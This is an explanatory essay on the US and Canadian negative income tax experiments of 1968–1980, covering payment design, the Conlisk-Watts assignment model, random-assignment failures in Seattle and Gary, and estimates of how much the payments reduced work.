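# The Negative Income Tax Experiments and the Evidence Needed on Cash Transfers Before AI-Driven Job Losses

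## The negative income tax and the five experiments that tested it

A negative income tax (NIT) is a cash payment to low-income families that shrinks as their earnings rise. Between 1968 and 1980, the United States ran four experiments with such payments, and Canada ran one. Researchers offered some poor families a guaranteed minimum income for several years, left similar families under the ordinary welfare system, and compared how much the two groups worked. *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?* (Riddell and Riddell, 2025), one of several recent studies that go back to the original data, describes these as the first large randomized field experiments in economics.

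The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, traced the negative income tax in *Income Maintenance Experiments* (1981) to a group of Treasury economists during the Second World War. One of them, Milton Friedman, set out the idea in his 1962 book *Capitalism and Freedom*. James Tobin, an economist well to Friedman's left, also supported it. Supporters on both the left and the right liked the prospect of replacing programs that had separate rules with one simple payment based only on family income.

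### How the payment works

Moffitt (1981), in *The negative income tax*, gives the formula as B = G − tY. In words:

payment = guarantee − (benefit-reduction rate × earnings), down to zero

The guarantee is what a family receives when it has no other income. The benefit-reduction rate, which the experimenters usually called the tax rate, is how much the payment falls for each dollar the family earns. Strictly, Y includes the family's other income as well as its earnings.

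In one plan from the largest of the five tests, the Seattle and Denver Income Maintenance Experiments (SIME/DIME), the guarantee was $3,800 a year for a family of four and the rate was 0.7. A family that earned $2,000 lost 70 cents of its payment per dollar earned, or $1,400, so it received $2,400 and had $4,400 in total. The payment fell to zero at the breakeven income of about $5,429, which is the guarantee divided by the rate ($3,800 / 0.7). The guarantee equals $17,600 in 2013 dollars, based on figures in Price and Song's *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance* (2017).

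Because the three numbers depend on each other, lowering the rate to encourage recipients to work also extends payments to more families. Suppose the guarantee stays at $3,800 but the rate drops to 0.5. Recipients now keep 50 cents of each extra dollar instead of 30, which gives them more reason to work. But the breakeven income rises to $7,600, so the program costs more and covers many more families, who then have less reason to work than before. The economist Gary Burtless found this conflict in simulations of national plans. Munnell's summary of them in *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* says that a lower rate encourages recipients to work but reduces work incentives for the population as a whole.

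The actual plans were more complicated than the formula. In some SIME/DIME plans, the average rate fell by 2.5 percentage points for every $1,000 earned. A family that started at 80% and earned $2,000 therefore faced an average rate of 75% and lost $1,500 of its payment. The program also deducted almost all other government benefits dollar for dollar, and it refunded income taxes up to the income at which a family would be equally well off without the plan. Each month, a family could still choose ordinary welfare instead of the experimental payment.

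### Why theory predicts less work

Harold Watts, one of the original experimenters, described the economics in *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments*, by Levine, Watts and colleagues. An NIT gives a family a lump sum and reduces how much the family keeps from each hour of work. The family can afford more time off because it has more money (the income effect), and it gives up less income for each hour it takes off (the substitution effect). Both effects point toward fewer hours of work.

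A worker who earns $2 an hour and works 1,000 hours a year would lose $2,000 by quitting if there were no plan. Under the plan above, quitting would lower the family's income from $4,400 to $3,800, a loss of only $600. Families somewhat above the breakeven income might also work less. A family that earned $6,000 would get nothing, but if it cut its earnings to $4,000 it would receive $1,000, so it would give up only $1,000 of income for a third less work.

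Theory could not predict how much less recipients would work. Elesh, Ladinsky and colleagues (1970), the sociologists running part of the first experiment, wrote in *The New Jersey-Pennsylvania Experiment* that they expected some people to choose to work less but could not say how much less. The size of the reduction mattered for more than the budget. Watts noted that if recipients took so much time off that their earnings fell by the full payment, they would be better off but no less poor in money terms, and the policy would fail as an antipoverty program.

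The effect of changing a plan is also harder to predict from theory than the effect of introducing one. Raising the benefit-reduction rate discourages work by reducing what a family gains from each hour, but it also shrinks the payment, which pushes the family to earn more. Either effect can be larger, which is one reason the experimenters wanted to test several combinations of guarantee and rate.

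### How it differs from welfare and from a universal basic income

The main cash welfare program of the time was Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which mostly supported single mothers. In most states a poor family with both parents at home could not get it. A variant for unemployed fathers existed, but Elesh and colleagues put its reach at fewer than 100,000 families. Payments were low and uneven: in January 1969 they averaged $43 a month per recipient, with $10 in Mississippi and $65 in Massachusetts. A couple working for low wages could end up with less than a single-parent family with the same needs, and many reformers thought that this encouraged parents to separate. (AFDC no longer exists. Fixed grants to the states replaced it from 1997, as the Administration for Children and Families (2025) notes.)

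For couples, an NIT was a new source of income, so economists firmly predicted that they would work less. The prediction was less certain for single mothers, because AFDC already guaranteed them some income and reduced it as they earned more. After Congress lowered the official reduction rate to 67% in 1967, an NIT with a rate of 50% still seemed likely to let them keep more of what they earned. Moffitt reports that economists had no prior expectation of a net change in work for this group, and that advocates had first promoted the NIT as a way to strengthen work incentives relative to welfare. But AFDC's deductions and local rules made the effective rate lower than the official one. Price and Song cite an estimate of 41% for Washington State in 1971, so a SIME/DIME plan with a rate of 50% or more often raised the rate single mothers faced.

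A flat guaranteed income, the design common in recent US trials, is regular cash with no work requirement, usually for a selected low-income group. One trial paid $1,000 a month for three years. Unlike an NIT payment, the amount does not shrink as recipients earn more. These trials therefore capture the income effect without the lower reward per hour of work, and their results do not carry over directly to an NIT. A government that scaled up this design would have to set an income limit, and a family that earned one dollar over it would lose the entire payment.

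A universal basic income (UBI) avoids the limit by paying everyone the same amount, whatever their income. Once taxes are counted, it is much like an NIT. If the government gives every family $3,800 and taxes all earnings at 70%, a family earning $2,000 again ends up with $4,400. It receives $3,800 and pays $1,400 in tax, instead of receiving $2,400 under an NIT. The gross cost of a UBI is higher, however, because the government must first collect the money that it pays to people who are not poor. Riddell and Riddell quote an estimate by the economists Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein that a UBI large enough to meet basic needs would cost about twice as much as all existing US transfers.

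This near-equivalence is why the old experiments still come up in debates about basic income. A small trial can pay people a UBI, but it cannot impose the taxes that would fund one. Widerquist (2024), in *The Negative Income Tax Experiments of the 1970s*, argues that an NIT is probably the closest thing to a national basic income that a small controlled experiment can test, because the shrinking payment imperfectly mimics the effect of the tax.

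### Why the government ran experiments

Congress set up the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO) in 1964 to coordinate the federal war on poverty. In October 1965 OEO proposed a national income guarantee, along with public service jobs, at an estimated cost of $4.7 billion. President Lyndon Johnson did not send the plan to Congress, nor a similar one the next year. GAO names two obstacles, the rising cost of the Vietnam War and the fear that many people would stop working if the government guaranteed their income.

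Existing statistics could not settle the argument about work. Welfare programs excluded most able-bodied men, so their records did not show how such men would respond to a guaranteed income. Ordinary surveys included some people with unearned income or low take-home wages, but these people differ from their neighbors in other ways, and it is hard to tell which difference explains their hours of work. OEO decided to create the change itself and observe the results. Planning for the first experiment, in New Jersey, began in June 1966. The Senate Finance Committee's *Materials Related to Welfare Research and Experimentation* (1978) quotes the researchers' own history, according to which OEO paid for a project to produce hard evidence because it had failed to persuade the president.

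Accounts differ on how open-minded OEO was. GAO wrote that OEO began planning convinced that its reform would pass once data had dispelled fears about its effect on work. Robert Levine, who ran research and planning at OEO, remembered the project as an attempt to find out whether the NIT would kill work incentives, not to prove that it would not. His colleague Walter Williams admitted that the staff hoped any reductions in work would be small, but said that they wanted a rigorous test anyway. I think these accounts are compatible, because an agency can favor a policy and still pay outsiders to test it. OEO's director of congressional relations doubted that the project would help the NIT in Congress, and called it "an experiment on how to kill a program on the Hill".

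### The five experiments

The New Jersey experiment came first and enrolled families in four of the state's cities and in Scranton, Pennsylvania. OEO then added a rural test, and the federal health and welfare department was responsible for the tests in Gary, Seattle and Denver. Canada's federal and provincial governments jointly ran the Manitoba Basic Annual Income Experiment (Mincome). The table takes the U.S. dates and counts from GAO, and the eligibility limits and Canadian sample size from Widerquist.

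| Experiment | Place | Dates | Families | Length of payments | Who was eligible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Jersey | Trenton, Paterson, Passaic and Jersey City, New Jersey; Scranton, Pennsylvania | 1968–72 | 1,357 | 3 years | Two-parent families with an able-bodied man aged 18–58 and income up to 150% of the poverty line |
| Rural | Duplin County, North Carolina; Pocahontas and Calhoun Counties, Iowa | 1969–73 | 809 | 3 years | Rural families with income up to 150% of the poverty line, mostly couples |
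| Gary | Gary, Indiana | 1971–74 | 1,799 | 3 years | Black families with a head aged 18–58 and income below 240% of the poverty line; 59% had a single parent |
| SIME/DIME | Seattle, Washington; Denver, Colorado | 1971–78 | 4,800 | 3 years (71%), 5 years (25%) or 20 years (4%, ended early in 1980) | Black, white and Hispanic families with at least one dependent and income below $11,000 (one parent) or $13,000 (two parents) |
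| Mincome | Winnipeg, Dauphin and scattered rural sites, Manitoba | 1974–78 | 1,300 | 3 years | Households with a head under 58 and income below C$13,000 for a family of four |

Some of these numbers differ between sources, usually for mundane reasons. For example, Widerquist lists 1,216 families for New Jersey, which is GAO's 1,357 minus the 141 that joined after the experiment began.

The planners chose sites to suit their research questions. OEO worried most about working men, so it wanted couples who had no welfare to fall back on, and New Jersey at first had no AFDC program for unemployed fathers. But in January 1969, a few months after the first payments, the state introduced one of the most generous such programs in the country. From then on, the New Jersey experiment, like the later ones, compared an NIT with existing welfare rather than with no welfare. Gary had many Black single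 mothers on AFDC, and Denver had a Mexican American population. In Dauphin, a small Manitoba town, every low-income family could join, which makes the town interesting but means it had no randomized control group.

Families sent in a monthly income report and received a payment by mail. None of the experiments required anyone to look for work. The researchers limited personal interviews to one every few months, because people may change their behavior simply because they know they are being studied.

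They also worried that the payments were temporary. Watts compared a three-year payment to a sale on leisure, during which people would take more time off than they would under a permanent program. But a worker who expects the money to end may keep a good job that a permanent guarantee would have let him leave. Because these effects work in opposite directions, SIME/DIME enrolled some families for five years and a small group for twenty to test whether the length of the guarantee changed the response.

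Through September 1980 the four US experiments cost about $110 million, including about $76 million for SIME/DIME. About $30 million went to families as payments, and the rest paid for administration, data collection and research. Around 8,750 families took part, and a little over 4,900 of them had a guaranteed income. The cost was high for social research at the time but small compared with the $4.7 billion program that OEO had wanted to enact.

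### Random assignment and the terms that go with it

A randomized experiment assigns families by chance to a treatment group, which is offered the payments, or a control group, which is not. With enough families, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, such as ambition or health. If the treatment group later works less, the payments are the likely cause. Random assignment also stops sponsors who want a particular answer from picking the families most likely to provide it. The NIT experiments randomized families only within assignment cells (subgroups such as one income band in one city), so a fair comparison has to be made cell by cell.

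An intent-to-treat estimate is the average difference in outcomes between everyone offered the program, whether or not they took it up, and everyone in the control group. Suppose 100 workers get the offer, 60 draw payments and cut their week by five hours, and the other 40 change nothing. The estimate is a reduction of three hours a week. It has to include people who never received a check because an NIT pays a family only when its earnings are low. Comparing only recipients with the controls would select people who were working little and make their low hours look like an effect of the payments.

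The groups can still differ by chance or because administrators make mistakes. A balance test checks for such differences by comparing the groups' earnings, hours worked, schooling, number of children and other traits before payments began. Analysts call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large. One significant difference among many comparisons may mean little, but a large difference in prior earnings is more serious in a study of work. Price and Song found a large difference in prior earnings in Seattle.

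Attrition, the loss of participants who stop answering surveys, can undo a good random assignment. It does the most harm when the reasons for leaving differ between the groups. The monthly check gave treated families with low earnings a reason to stay, but treated families near the breakeven income had almost no reason to. If the higher earners drop out, the treatment group will appear to work less than it actually did. OEO set its income limits low partly so that most families would receive enough money to stay interested.

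The losses were still large. In Gary, attrition and exclusions cut the sample from 1,799 families to 967. In New Jersey, the main analysis used only 693 of the 1,357 families. Of the rest, 269 had moved away, refused interviews or otherwise dropped out, and the researchers excluded the 141 late entrants and another 254 families that had broken up during the experiment. Excluding the families that broke up could itself bias the results. If the payments affected whether couples stayed together, random assignment would no longer ensure that the remaining treatment and control groups were alike.

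## How families were assigned to plans, and where random assignment failed

The experimenters had a fixed budget and a set of plans that differed greatly in cost. A very poor family on a generous plan could cost several times as much as a family near its breakeven income, so giving every family an equal chance at every plan would have meant a much smaller sample. To make better use of the budget, the experiments assigned families to plans using a model devised by the economists John Conlisk and Harold Watts. But this meant the treated families as a whole no longer resembled the control families as a whole.

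### The Conlisk-Watts model

The model starts from each family's normal income, roughly what it earns in a typical year. Watts (1969), in *Graduated Work Incentives*, explained how researchers estimated this in New Jersey. Interviewers screened households in poor neighborhoods and asked about their income over the past year. Because a single year can be unusually good or bad, the researchers also predicted each household's income from its other characteristics and set normal income between the prediction and the reported figure. They then sorted the eligible families into income bands.

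Next, the planners worked out what each plan would cost for a family in each income band. New Jersey had nine plans, with benefit-reduction rates of 30%, 50% or 70% and guarantees from 50% to 125% of a schedule close to the poverty line ($3,300 for a family of four). Under a plan with a 125% guarantee and a 50% rate, a family of four with a normal income of $2,000 would draw about $3,125 a year, and one with $4,500 would draw $1,875. With a 50% guarantee and the same rate, the poorer family would draw $650 and the other nothing.

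The price also depended on how much a family would cut its work, which the experiment was meant to measure, so the researchers ran the calculation with a range of guesses. Watts thought they were more likely to be wrong about the overall size of the response than about which plans would produce the larger ones. If so, the total cost might differ from their estimate, but the division of families among plans would still be about right.

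The last step was to decide how many families each pairing should get. Hausman and Wise (1985), in *Technical Problems in Social Experimentation*, write out the problem for SIME/DIME: make the estimated differences between the plans and the control group as precise as possible without exceeding the budget. If every difference matters equally, the solution is

number of families in a pairing ∝ 1 / √(cost per family)

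A pairing that costs four times as much therefore gets half as many families. In the New Jersey example, the pairing that costs $3,125 would get fewer than half as many families as the one that costs $650 (ignoring the cost of interviews). Control families cost little and serve as the comparison for every plan, so the formula gives them more places than any single plan, though they typically made up only about 40% of the sample. The only random step came after this, when families within a band were assigned to the available places.

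As a result, Riddell and Riddell report, very poor families were less likely and better-off families more likely to get a generous plan than under pure random assignment. Hausman and Wise report the same pattern in Seattle and Denver, but they explain the costs differently. They say the designers expected costs to rise with income, partly because the government would lose tax revenue when better-paid families cut their hours. In the highest of the seven income bands, the designers made every family a control.

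### Why a simple comparison misleads

In an invented example with two income bands, the payments reduce work by 100 hours a year in both bands. Poorer families cost more to treat, so they make up 40% of the treatment group but 60% of the control group.

| Income band | Treated families | Their average hours | Control families | Their average hours | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
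| Lower | 40 | 900 | 60 | 1,000 | −100 |
| Upper | 60 | 1,700 | 40 | 1,800 | −100 |
| Everyone | 100 | 1,380 | 100 | 1,320 | +60 |

Within each band, treated families work 100 hours less than control families, so any weighted average of the two differences is also −100 hours. The bottom row shows treated families working 60 hours more on average only because more of them come from the upper band.

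Comparing all treated families with all control families can also overstate the effect. Suppose we add a top band with no treated families, as in Seattle and Denver, and 40 control families who work 2,200 hours. The control average rises to 1,571 hours, and the comparison gives a reduction of 191 hours, almost twice the true effect.

In this example each income band is one assignment cell. Winnipeg's two-parent families also had just four cells, one for each income band. Denver had 45 possible cells for two-parent families alone, because it used five income bands, three racial groups and three program lengths. Analysts usually make the comparison with a regression that gives each cell its own baseline. Riddell and Riddell point out that early studies often adjusted for income band, race and program length separately. Separate adjustments are not enough if, for example, the designers treated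 a large share of the low-income families in one racial group and a small share in another.

Comparisons between plans have the same problem. Keeley and Robins (1980) explain in *Experimental Design, the Conlisk-Watts Assignment Model, and the Proper Estimation of Behavioral Response* that the traits used for assignment may affect how strongly a family responds to the payments, as well as how much it works. If generous plans have more better-off families, and those families respond less, generous plans will appear to reduce work less than they do. Analysts then have to let the effect of the payments differ by income band too, to compare plans and to project the results to the whole country.

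Using income to select and assign families causes so much trouble because income is persistent. Hausman and Wise estimated that the part of earnings in New Jersey not explained by people's measured traits had a correlation of 0.85 between one year and another. Whatever made a family poor before the experiment mostly continued during it. They recommend keeping past income out of both selection and assignment. But simulations in *In pursuit of balance* (2008), a study of how researchers randomize in practice, suggest that sorting people into groups before the lottery helps most when samples are small and the outcome is very persistent, so income bands were a reasonable idea. The damage came from giving the bands different odds of treatment. Equal odds would have avoided it, but at a higher cost per family.

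### Many plans and few families in each

SIME/DIME tested 11 NIT plans. Cain and Wissoker (1987) explain in *Do income maintenance programs break up marriages?* that it also tested job counseling with subsidized training, at three levels of subsidy. Some families were offered only the training and some only the NIT, but the largest group got both. The 12 NIT options (11 plans or none) and four training options (three subsidy levels or none) allow 48 combinations, before subdividing by program length, income, race or city.

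Hausman and Wise count 59 groups in a simplified analysis of this design, and more than 200 with all the combinations that the assignment model used. Dividing 4,800 families evenly among 200 groups puts 24 in each. Suppose that annual hours worked among otherwise similar men have a standard deviation of 600. The difference between 12 treated and 12 control men then has a standard error of about 245 hours, which is far too large to reliably detect a true effect of 100 hours. With 2,400 treated and 2,400 control men, the standard error is about 17 hours.

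Analysts could pool all the plans and estimate one average effect, which is precise but describes no plan that Congress could enact. Or they could assume a formula for how work depends on the guarantee and the tax rate, and use families on every plan to estimate it. Hausman and Wise object that the reason to pay for an experiment was to avoid such assumptions. Using the data only to produce more model-based estimates, they write, "is to travel to Rome to buy canned peas". They would have preferred precise estimates for one or a few plans, with simple interpolation for plans in between.

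There were good reasons to test many plans, though. Nobody knew which guarantee and tax rate Congress might choose. Watts also argued that comparing paid groups with one another would remove much of the distortion that comes from being in an experiment, since all of them share it. At a 1986 conference that Munnell summarizes, Robert Spiegelman, the director of SIME/DIME, said the variation among plans had given good measures of the income and substitution effects. The economist Orley Ashenfelter disagreed, saying the experiments provided no direct information on whether a higher tax rate or a larger guarantee reduced work more. He feared that the published estimates mostly reflected what the modelers already believed.

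Tax rates in Seattle and Denver ran only from 50% to 80%. According to Charles Metcalf, another participant, the policymakers who paid for the experiments were reluctant to test anything they considered extreme. Because the groups were small and their plans were similar, the experiments could measure the effect of being offered some NIT much better than the effect of changing its terms.

### Temporary payments and a permanent program

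Even a perfect comparison within cells measures only the response to temporary payments. The temporary "sale on leisure" that Watts described can exaggerate the substitution effect, and the payments may have affected the timing of home purchases in a similar way. Families in Gary and SIME/DIME became more likely to own their homes, but Munnell's summary suggests that they had probably just bought sooner than planned.

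The income effect, on the other hand, is likely to be smaller than it would be under a permanent program. A family that receives $1,000 a year for three years and spreads the money over 30 years of work is $100 a year richer, ignoring interest. A permanent program would make it $1,000 a year richer. This comparison assumes that the family plans decades ahead and can save. A family that lives from one check to the next might respond to a temporary payment much as it would to a permanent one. Watts admitted in 1969 that "nobody even knows whether three years is a long or short time horizon" for poor families.

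The plan should determine which distortion is larger. A high guarantee with a low tax rate affects work mainly by making the family richer, so a short experiment probably understates the response. A low guarantee with a high tax rate affects work more by reducing what the family keeps from each hour worked, so a short experiment could overstate the response. Gary Burtless, who surveyed the work results for the conference, expected short experiments to understate the response to a permanent program, particularly for plans with high guarantees and low tax rates.

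The New Jersey researchers tried to reduce the problem by analyzing only the middle two years. They reasoned that families were still getting used to the plan in the first six months and preparing for its end in the last six. This discarded a third of the observations, and families in the middle two years still knew that the payments would end.

A better check is to vary the length of the guarantee, as SIME/DIME did. If families with a five-year guarantee reduce their work more than families with a three-year guarantee during the same period, a permanent program would probably reduce work even more. Riddell and Riddell found that almost all the Denver families with a twenty-year guarantee had started as controls, and that staff had switched them to the program after the original random assignment. They leave this group, which should have been the most informative, out of their analysis.

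### New Jersey's new welfare program

An experiment's results also depend on what aid the control group can get elsewhere. The 155 families in Trenton enrolled in August 1968, a few months before New Jersey opened welfare to unemployed fathers. Enrollment in Paterson and Passaic began in January 1969, the month the new program started, and Jersey City followed in May. Scranton, which enrolled in October, was under Pennsylvania law. Most families in the New Jersey sites, treated or not, qualified for the new program.

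Watts reported that the new welfare benefits were higher than those of every experimental plan except the most generous. He thought they were roughly comparable to a 125% guarantee with a 70% tax rate, which would give a family of four with no earnings about $4,125. The lowest experimental guarantee would give the same family $1,650. None of the seven plans in Trenton had a guarantee above 100%, and the researchers planned to add the two 125% plans in the later cities. Families also began choosing each month between welfare and the experimental payment, a rule that Gary, SIME/DIME and Mincome later copied.

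This changed what the experiment measured. A treated father who lost his job while on one of the less generous plans would do better on welfare, and the terms of his plan then had little effect on whether he worked. A control father could now get support as well, and might also work less. Both effects tend to narrow the difference in work between the groups. The state cut welfare benefits substantially in July 1971, which changed the comparison again. Riddell and Riddell add that New Jersey had a smaller state welfare program for two-parent families even before 1969, so the control group may never have been entirely without access to welfare.

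At the 1986 conference, Arnold Zellner and Peter Rossi criticized comparing the plans with existing welfare rather than with no program. Metcalf replied that taking control families off AFDC would have been extremely unrealistic. He was surely right for a government that wants to replace its welfare system. But the results are then relative to one state's welfare rules in particular years, and New Jersey's rules changed twice while families were receiving payments.

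### What went wrong in Seattle and Gary

The original researchers knew that treated and control families differed before the payments began, and they expected this because of the assignment model. But they apparently never reported a balance test within cells. Riddell and Riddell (2021), in *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax*, searched the final reports from Gary and SIME/DIME and the later journal articles, and found no discussion of whether random assignment might have failed. Their tests for single mothers suggested it had failed in Seattle and Gary. In 2025 they repeated the tests for two-parent families and got the same result.

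In Seattle, before the experiment began, treated men earned $159 a month less than control men in the same cells. The average man earned $392 a month. For women, the gap was $47 and the average was $86. Treated men and women were also more likely to have been on welfare, by more than four percentage points, in a sample where about 9% received it.

Riddell and Riddell suspect that differences in enrollment dates undermined random assignment in Seattle. All of the city's control families enrolled in December 1970, while the treated families enrolled between October 1970 and October 1971, half of them in the last three months. Boeing, the city's dominant employer, was close to collapse at the time. Unemployment peaked at 14% in the spring and summer of 1971, compared with 4.5% nationally. Many treated families therefore joined just after the worst of the slump, whereas the controls had joined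 before it.

In Gary, enrollment ran from October 1970 to October 1971. The steel mills began to cut jobs in June 1971, and newspapers expected 25,000 layoffs in a city of 175,000 people. Treated and control families both entered throughout the year, but the share that entered before June differed by 14 percentage points between the two groups. The treatment group was better off, with treated men six points more likely to have had a job and treated women six points less likely to have been on welfare.

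The results for two-parent families in Denver, New Jersey and Winnipeg were consistent with random assignment. Riddell and Riddell ran 12 comparisons in each place, covering work, welfare, age, young children and a few other traits. With random assignment, about one of the 12 should be significant at the 10% level by chance. Denver and New Jersey had one each and Winnipeg had none. Gary had three, and Seattle had five, four of them significant at the 1% level.

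### How much a balance test can prove

Chance is unlikely to explain the differences in Seattle, which are large and also appear among single mothers, a separate set of families who went through the same intake. Like treated couples, treated single mothers in Seattle had worked less and relied more on welfare before the experiment than their controls. In Gary, treated single mothers were 11 percentage points less likely than controls to have been on welfare, and the difference among couples was in the same direction.

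But a failed balance test does not show that anyone rigged or botched the lottery. The analyst has to know which groups of families the designers gave better odds of treatment, and if the analyst leaves one out, a fair lottery will look unfair. Hausman and Wise mention that SIME/DIME staff used some qualitative judgment when they placed families in income bands, so nobody can reproduce the process exactly. The New Jersey documentation is so thin that Riddell and Riddell had to infer that assignment depended partly on site.

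Some of the Seattle gap could also come from observing the two groups over different periods. Riddell and Riddell write that they tested only the first nine months of the records, before any family had entered. If so, both groups faced the same economy, and the gap must come from which families ended up in each group. However, the sample has 19,062 monthly observations on 1,156 men, or more than 16 months per man, which would fit a test that used every month before each family's own entry. Such a test would follow control families only until December 1970 but many treated families through the slump of 1971, so the groups could look different even if random assignment had worked perfectly.

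Neither version explains everything. A slump should reduce hours as well as earnings, yet treated men in Seattle had worked almost as many hours as the controls, so their recorded pay per hour must have been much lower. Laid-off aerospace workers taking worse jobs might explain this, but so might an error in the earnings data. Comparing all families over the same calendar months, with hours, wages and earnings shown separately, would help distinguish these explanations.

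Whatever the cause, treated families in Seattle were already earning less than control families before the payments began, so a simple comparison of the two groups is hard to trust. The treated families would probably have continued to earn less without payments, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much the payments reduced earnings. The same imbalance could distort other results, including the finding that payments broke up marriages, which Riddell and Riddell trace to Seattle alone. In Gary, the bias in the results for men probably runs in the opposite direction and hides part of any reduction in work.

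Researchers can try to correct for this by comparing changes instead of levels, as Riddell and Riddell (2021) did for single mothers. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the payments, which is doubtful after a slump. Suppose that a treated man earned $300 a month at the bottom of the recession and would have recovered to $450 without the payments, while a control man earned $450 throughout. If the payments led the treated man to work less and he recovered only to $400, this method would show that they raised his earnings by $100, when they actually lowered them by $50.

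Treated and control groups that passed the test for balance may still have differed. In Winnipeg, treated men had worked 70 hours a year more than controls before the payments, about 7% of the average. Because the sample was small, only a gap of more than roughly 105 hours would have been significant at the 5% level, so the test could have missed a fairly serious imbalance. In New Jersey, treated men had worked 21 hours less than controls in the quarter before payments began. That is only 5% of their average hours, but about twice the effect on hours that Riddell and Riddell estimate for the same men. Their estimates adjust for whether each person had a job beforehand, which should remove part of the difference, but not differences in hours among men who were already working.

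## What the experiments found about work, and how reanalysis changed it

In its 1981 report, GAO relayed the Department of Health and Human Services' summary of the four US experiments. For a guarantee near the poverty line and a benefit-reduction rate of 50%, the department estimated that husbands would work 2 hours a week less, a 6% drop from an average of 33.3 hours. Wives would work 2.5 hours less, a 20% drop from 12.5 hours, and single mothers 2.8 hours less, a 15% drop from 18.7 hours. The averages are low because they evidently include people without jobs. The department concluded that the plans had not caused large reductions in work.

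Some of these estimates became much smaller when researchers later checked them against employers' records, while a 2025 reanalysis made others larger.

### The original estimates

Gary Burtless collected the results from the experiments' final reports and related studies for the 1986 conference whose proceedings Munnell edited. Each figure below is the difference in annual hours worked between treated and control adults, adjusted for the traits used to assign them to groups and for others such as age and schooling.

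| Experiment | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Jersey | −21 (−1.2%) | −56 (−24.6%) | none enrolled |
| Rural | −56 (−2.8%) | −178 (−27.9%) | too few |
| Gary | −114 (−6.5%) | +14 (+5.0%) | −112 (−30.0%) |
| Seattle-Denver | −164 (−8.8%) | −128 (−17.9%) | −144 (−14.0%) |
| Average, weighted by sample size | −119 (−7.0%) | −93 (−17.0%) | −133 (−17.0%) |

Almost all of the Seattle-Denver estimates were statistically significant, but many from the other experiments were not. Burtless attributes this to Seattle and Denver's more generous plans, which should reduce work more, and their much larger sample, which makes any given reduction easier to detect. Seattle and Denver also supply more than half the weight in the averages for couples and two-thirds for single mothers. The average for single mothers is especially uncertain because it comes entirely from Gary,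 Seattle and Denver, and random assignment appears to have failed in Gary and Seattle.

The estimates also depend on who made them. In a 1985 survey that Riddell and Riddell cite, the economist Philip Robins estimated that husbands in Gary worked 35 fewer hours a year, instead of 114 fewer, and that wives there worked 58 fewer hours, instead of 14 more. Both differences are within the margin of error. For Seattle and Denver, he estimated that husbands worked 113 fewer hours and wives 141 fewer, and that the share with a job fell by 4 percentage points for husbands and 8 for wives.

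In the Gary and Seattle-Denver experiments, analysts found that jobs ended sooner and that people spent longer unemployed or out of the labor force before the next one. People who stayed in work kept nearly the same weekly hours. An average reduction of two hours a week therefore reflects a fairly small number of people who were out of work for longer.

Watts (1971), in *Mid-Experiment Report on Basic Labor-Supply Response*, looked at 943 New Jersey couples after one year of payments. Husbands worked 6% less and wives 25% less than their counterparts in the control group, although neither difference was statistically significant. Other earners in the household, such as teenage and adult children, worked 41% less, and this difference was statistically significant. In the experiments generally, according to the conference paper on schooling, higher school attendance offset nearly all of the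 reduction in young people's work.

Watts also found that total hours in these families fell by 12% but their earnings fell by only 4%, because treated families reported 9% more pay per hour. The cash payments are unlikely to have raised wages that quickly. Treated families had to fill in an income form every month, so they may have learned sooner than the controls to report their pay before deductions. If so, hours are a better measure than earnings for New Jersey.

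### Small in hours, large in cost

Supporters of an NIT found these results reassuring. Few people had stopped working, and the economist Robert Solow told the 1986 conference that the effect was hardly large enough to endanger the nation's labor supply. Burtless used the same results to show that an NIT would be an expensive way to raise couples' incomes.

In Seattle and Denver, eligible couples received about $2,700 more a year in transfers than control couples, in 1985 dollars. But together they earned about $1,800 less, so their income rose by only about $900. Taxpayers spent about $3 for every $1 of extra income.

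The average benefit-reduction rate was about 50%, which makes it possible to see where the money went. If nobody had worked less, the extra payment would have been $1,800, and the family would have kept it all. Because earnings fell by $1,800, the payment rose by half that amount, or $900. The government paid more and the family gained less. (Burtless notes that the true gain was a little over $900, since families also paid less tax on their lower earnings.)

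His percentages imply that these couples would otherwise have earned about $20,800 a year. The $1,800 drop in their earnings is about 9% of that, but two-thirds of the extra payment. An NIT tops up earnings that are usually much larger than the payment, so a small percentage cut in earnings can offset a large part of the payment.

GAO reported a lower figure from government simulations of national programs, in which reductions in work accounted for up to 27% of the net cost. That figure counts only the extra payments made because people work less. The comparable number in Burtless's calculation is $900 out of $2,700, or one-third, rather than two-thirds.

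The trade-off was better for single mothers. In the second year in Seattle and Denver, their lost earnings came to 39% of the average payment, compared with 68% for couples. Burtless concluded that a moderately generous NIT was much more feasible for single parents. He acknowledged that paying single parents on better terms gives couples a reason to separate.

Robert Hall, one of the economists who commented on the survey, rejected the calculation. He argued that an NIT uses up almost no goods or services because it moves money between people. The "cost" in Burtless's ratio is the payments minus whatever the benefit reduction recovers, and Hall saw no economic reason to treat this recovery differently from any other tax. Most plans recover much of their money this way, so the net cost is small, which makes the ratio look alarming. Hall thought the percentage fall in earnings was the best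 measure.

Hall is right that the ratio does not measure economic waste. It also ignores the value of the time that families gained, which they may have spent with their children or looking for a better job. But a legislature that wants to raise poor families' money incomes has to know how much tax revenue that will take. It can estimate this from the ratio but not from the percentage fall in earnings, which is useful for other questions.

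The cost of raising poor households' incomes was also lower than some economists had claimed. Edgar Browning and William Johnson estimated in 1984 that moving one more dollar to the poorest 40% of households would reduce the income of everyone else by $9.51. Burtless used the experimental results to simulate national plans. Under the most generous plan he considered, lost earnings offset 47 cents of each dollar of added transfers, so raising poor households' incomes by one dollar would take about $1.89 in taxes, or 1 / (1 − 0.47). This figure leaves out how taxpayers would respond to higher taxes, but the one simulation that included their response found that they would work slightly more to make up for the lost income.

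### From the experiments to a national program

The best evidence on how people would respond to a permanent program comes from families in Seattle and Denver with a five-year guarantee. By the third and fourth years, husbands in this group were working 13% less than controls, about twice the reduction in the second year among husbands with a three-year guarantee. The reduction reached 27% for wives in the fourth and fifth years and 32% for single mothers in the fifth.

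Part of this was slow adjustment. Philip Robins and Richard West estimated that husbands took 2.4 years to make 90% of their eventual response, wives took 3.6 years and single mothers took 4.5 years. But among couples, the five-year group had reduced their work more than the three-year group at the same point in time, which suggests that the length of the guarantee mattered too.

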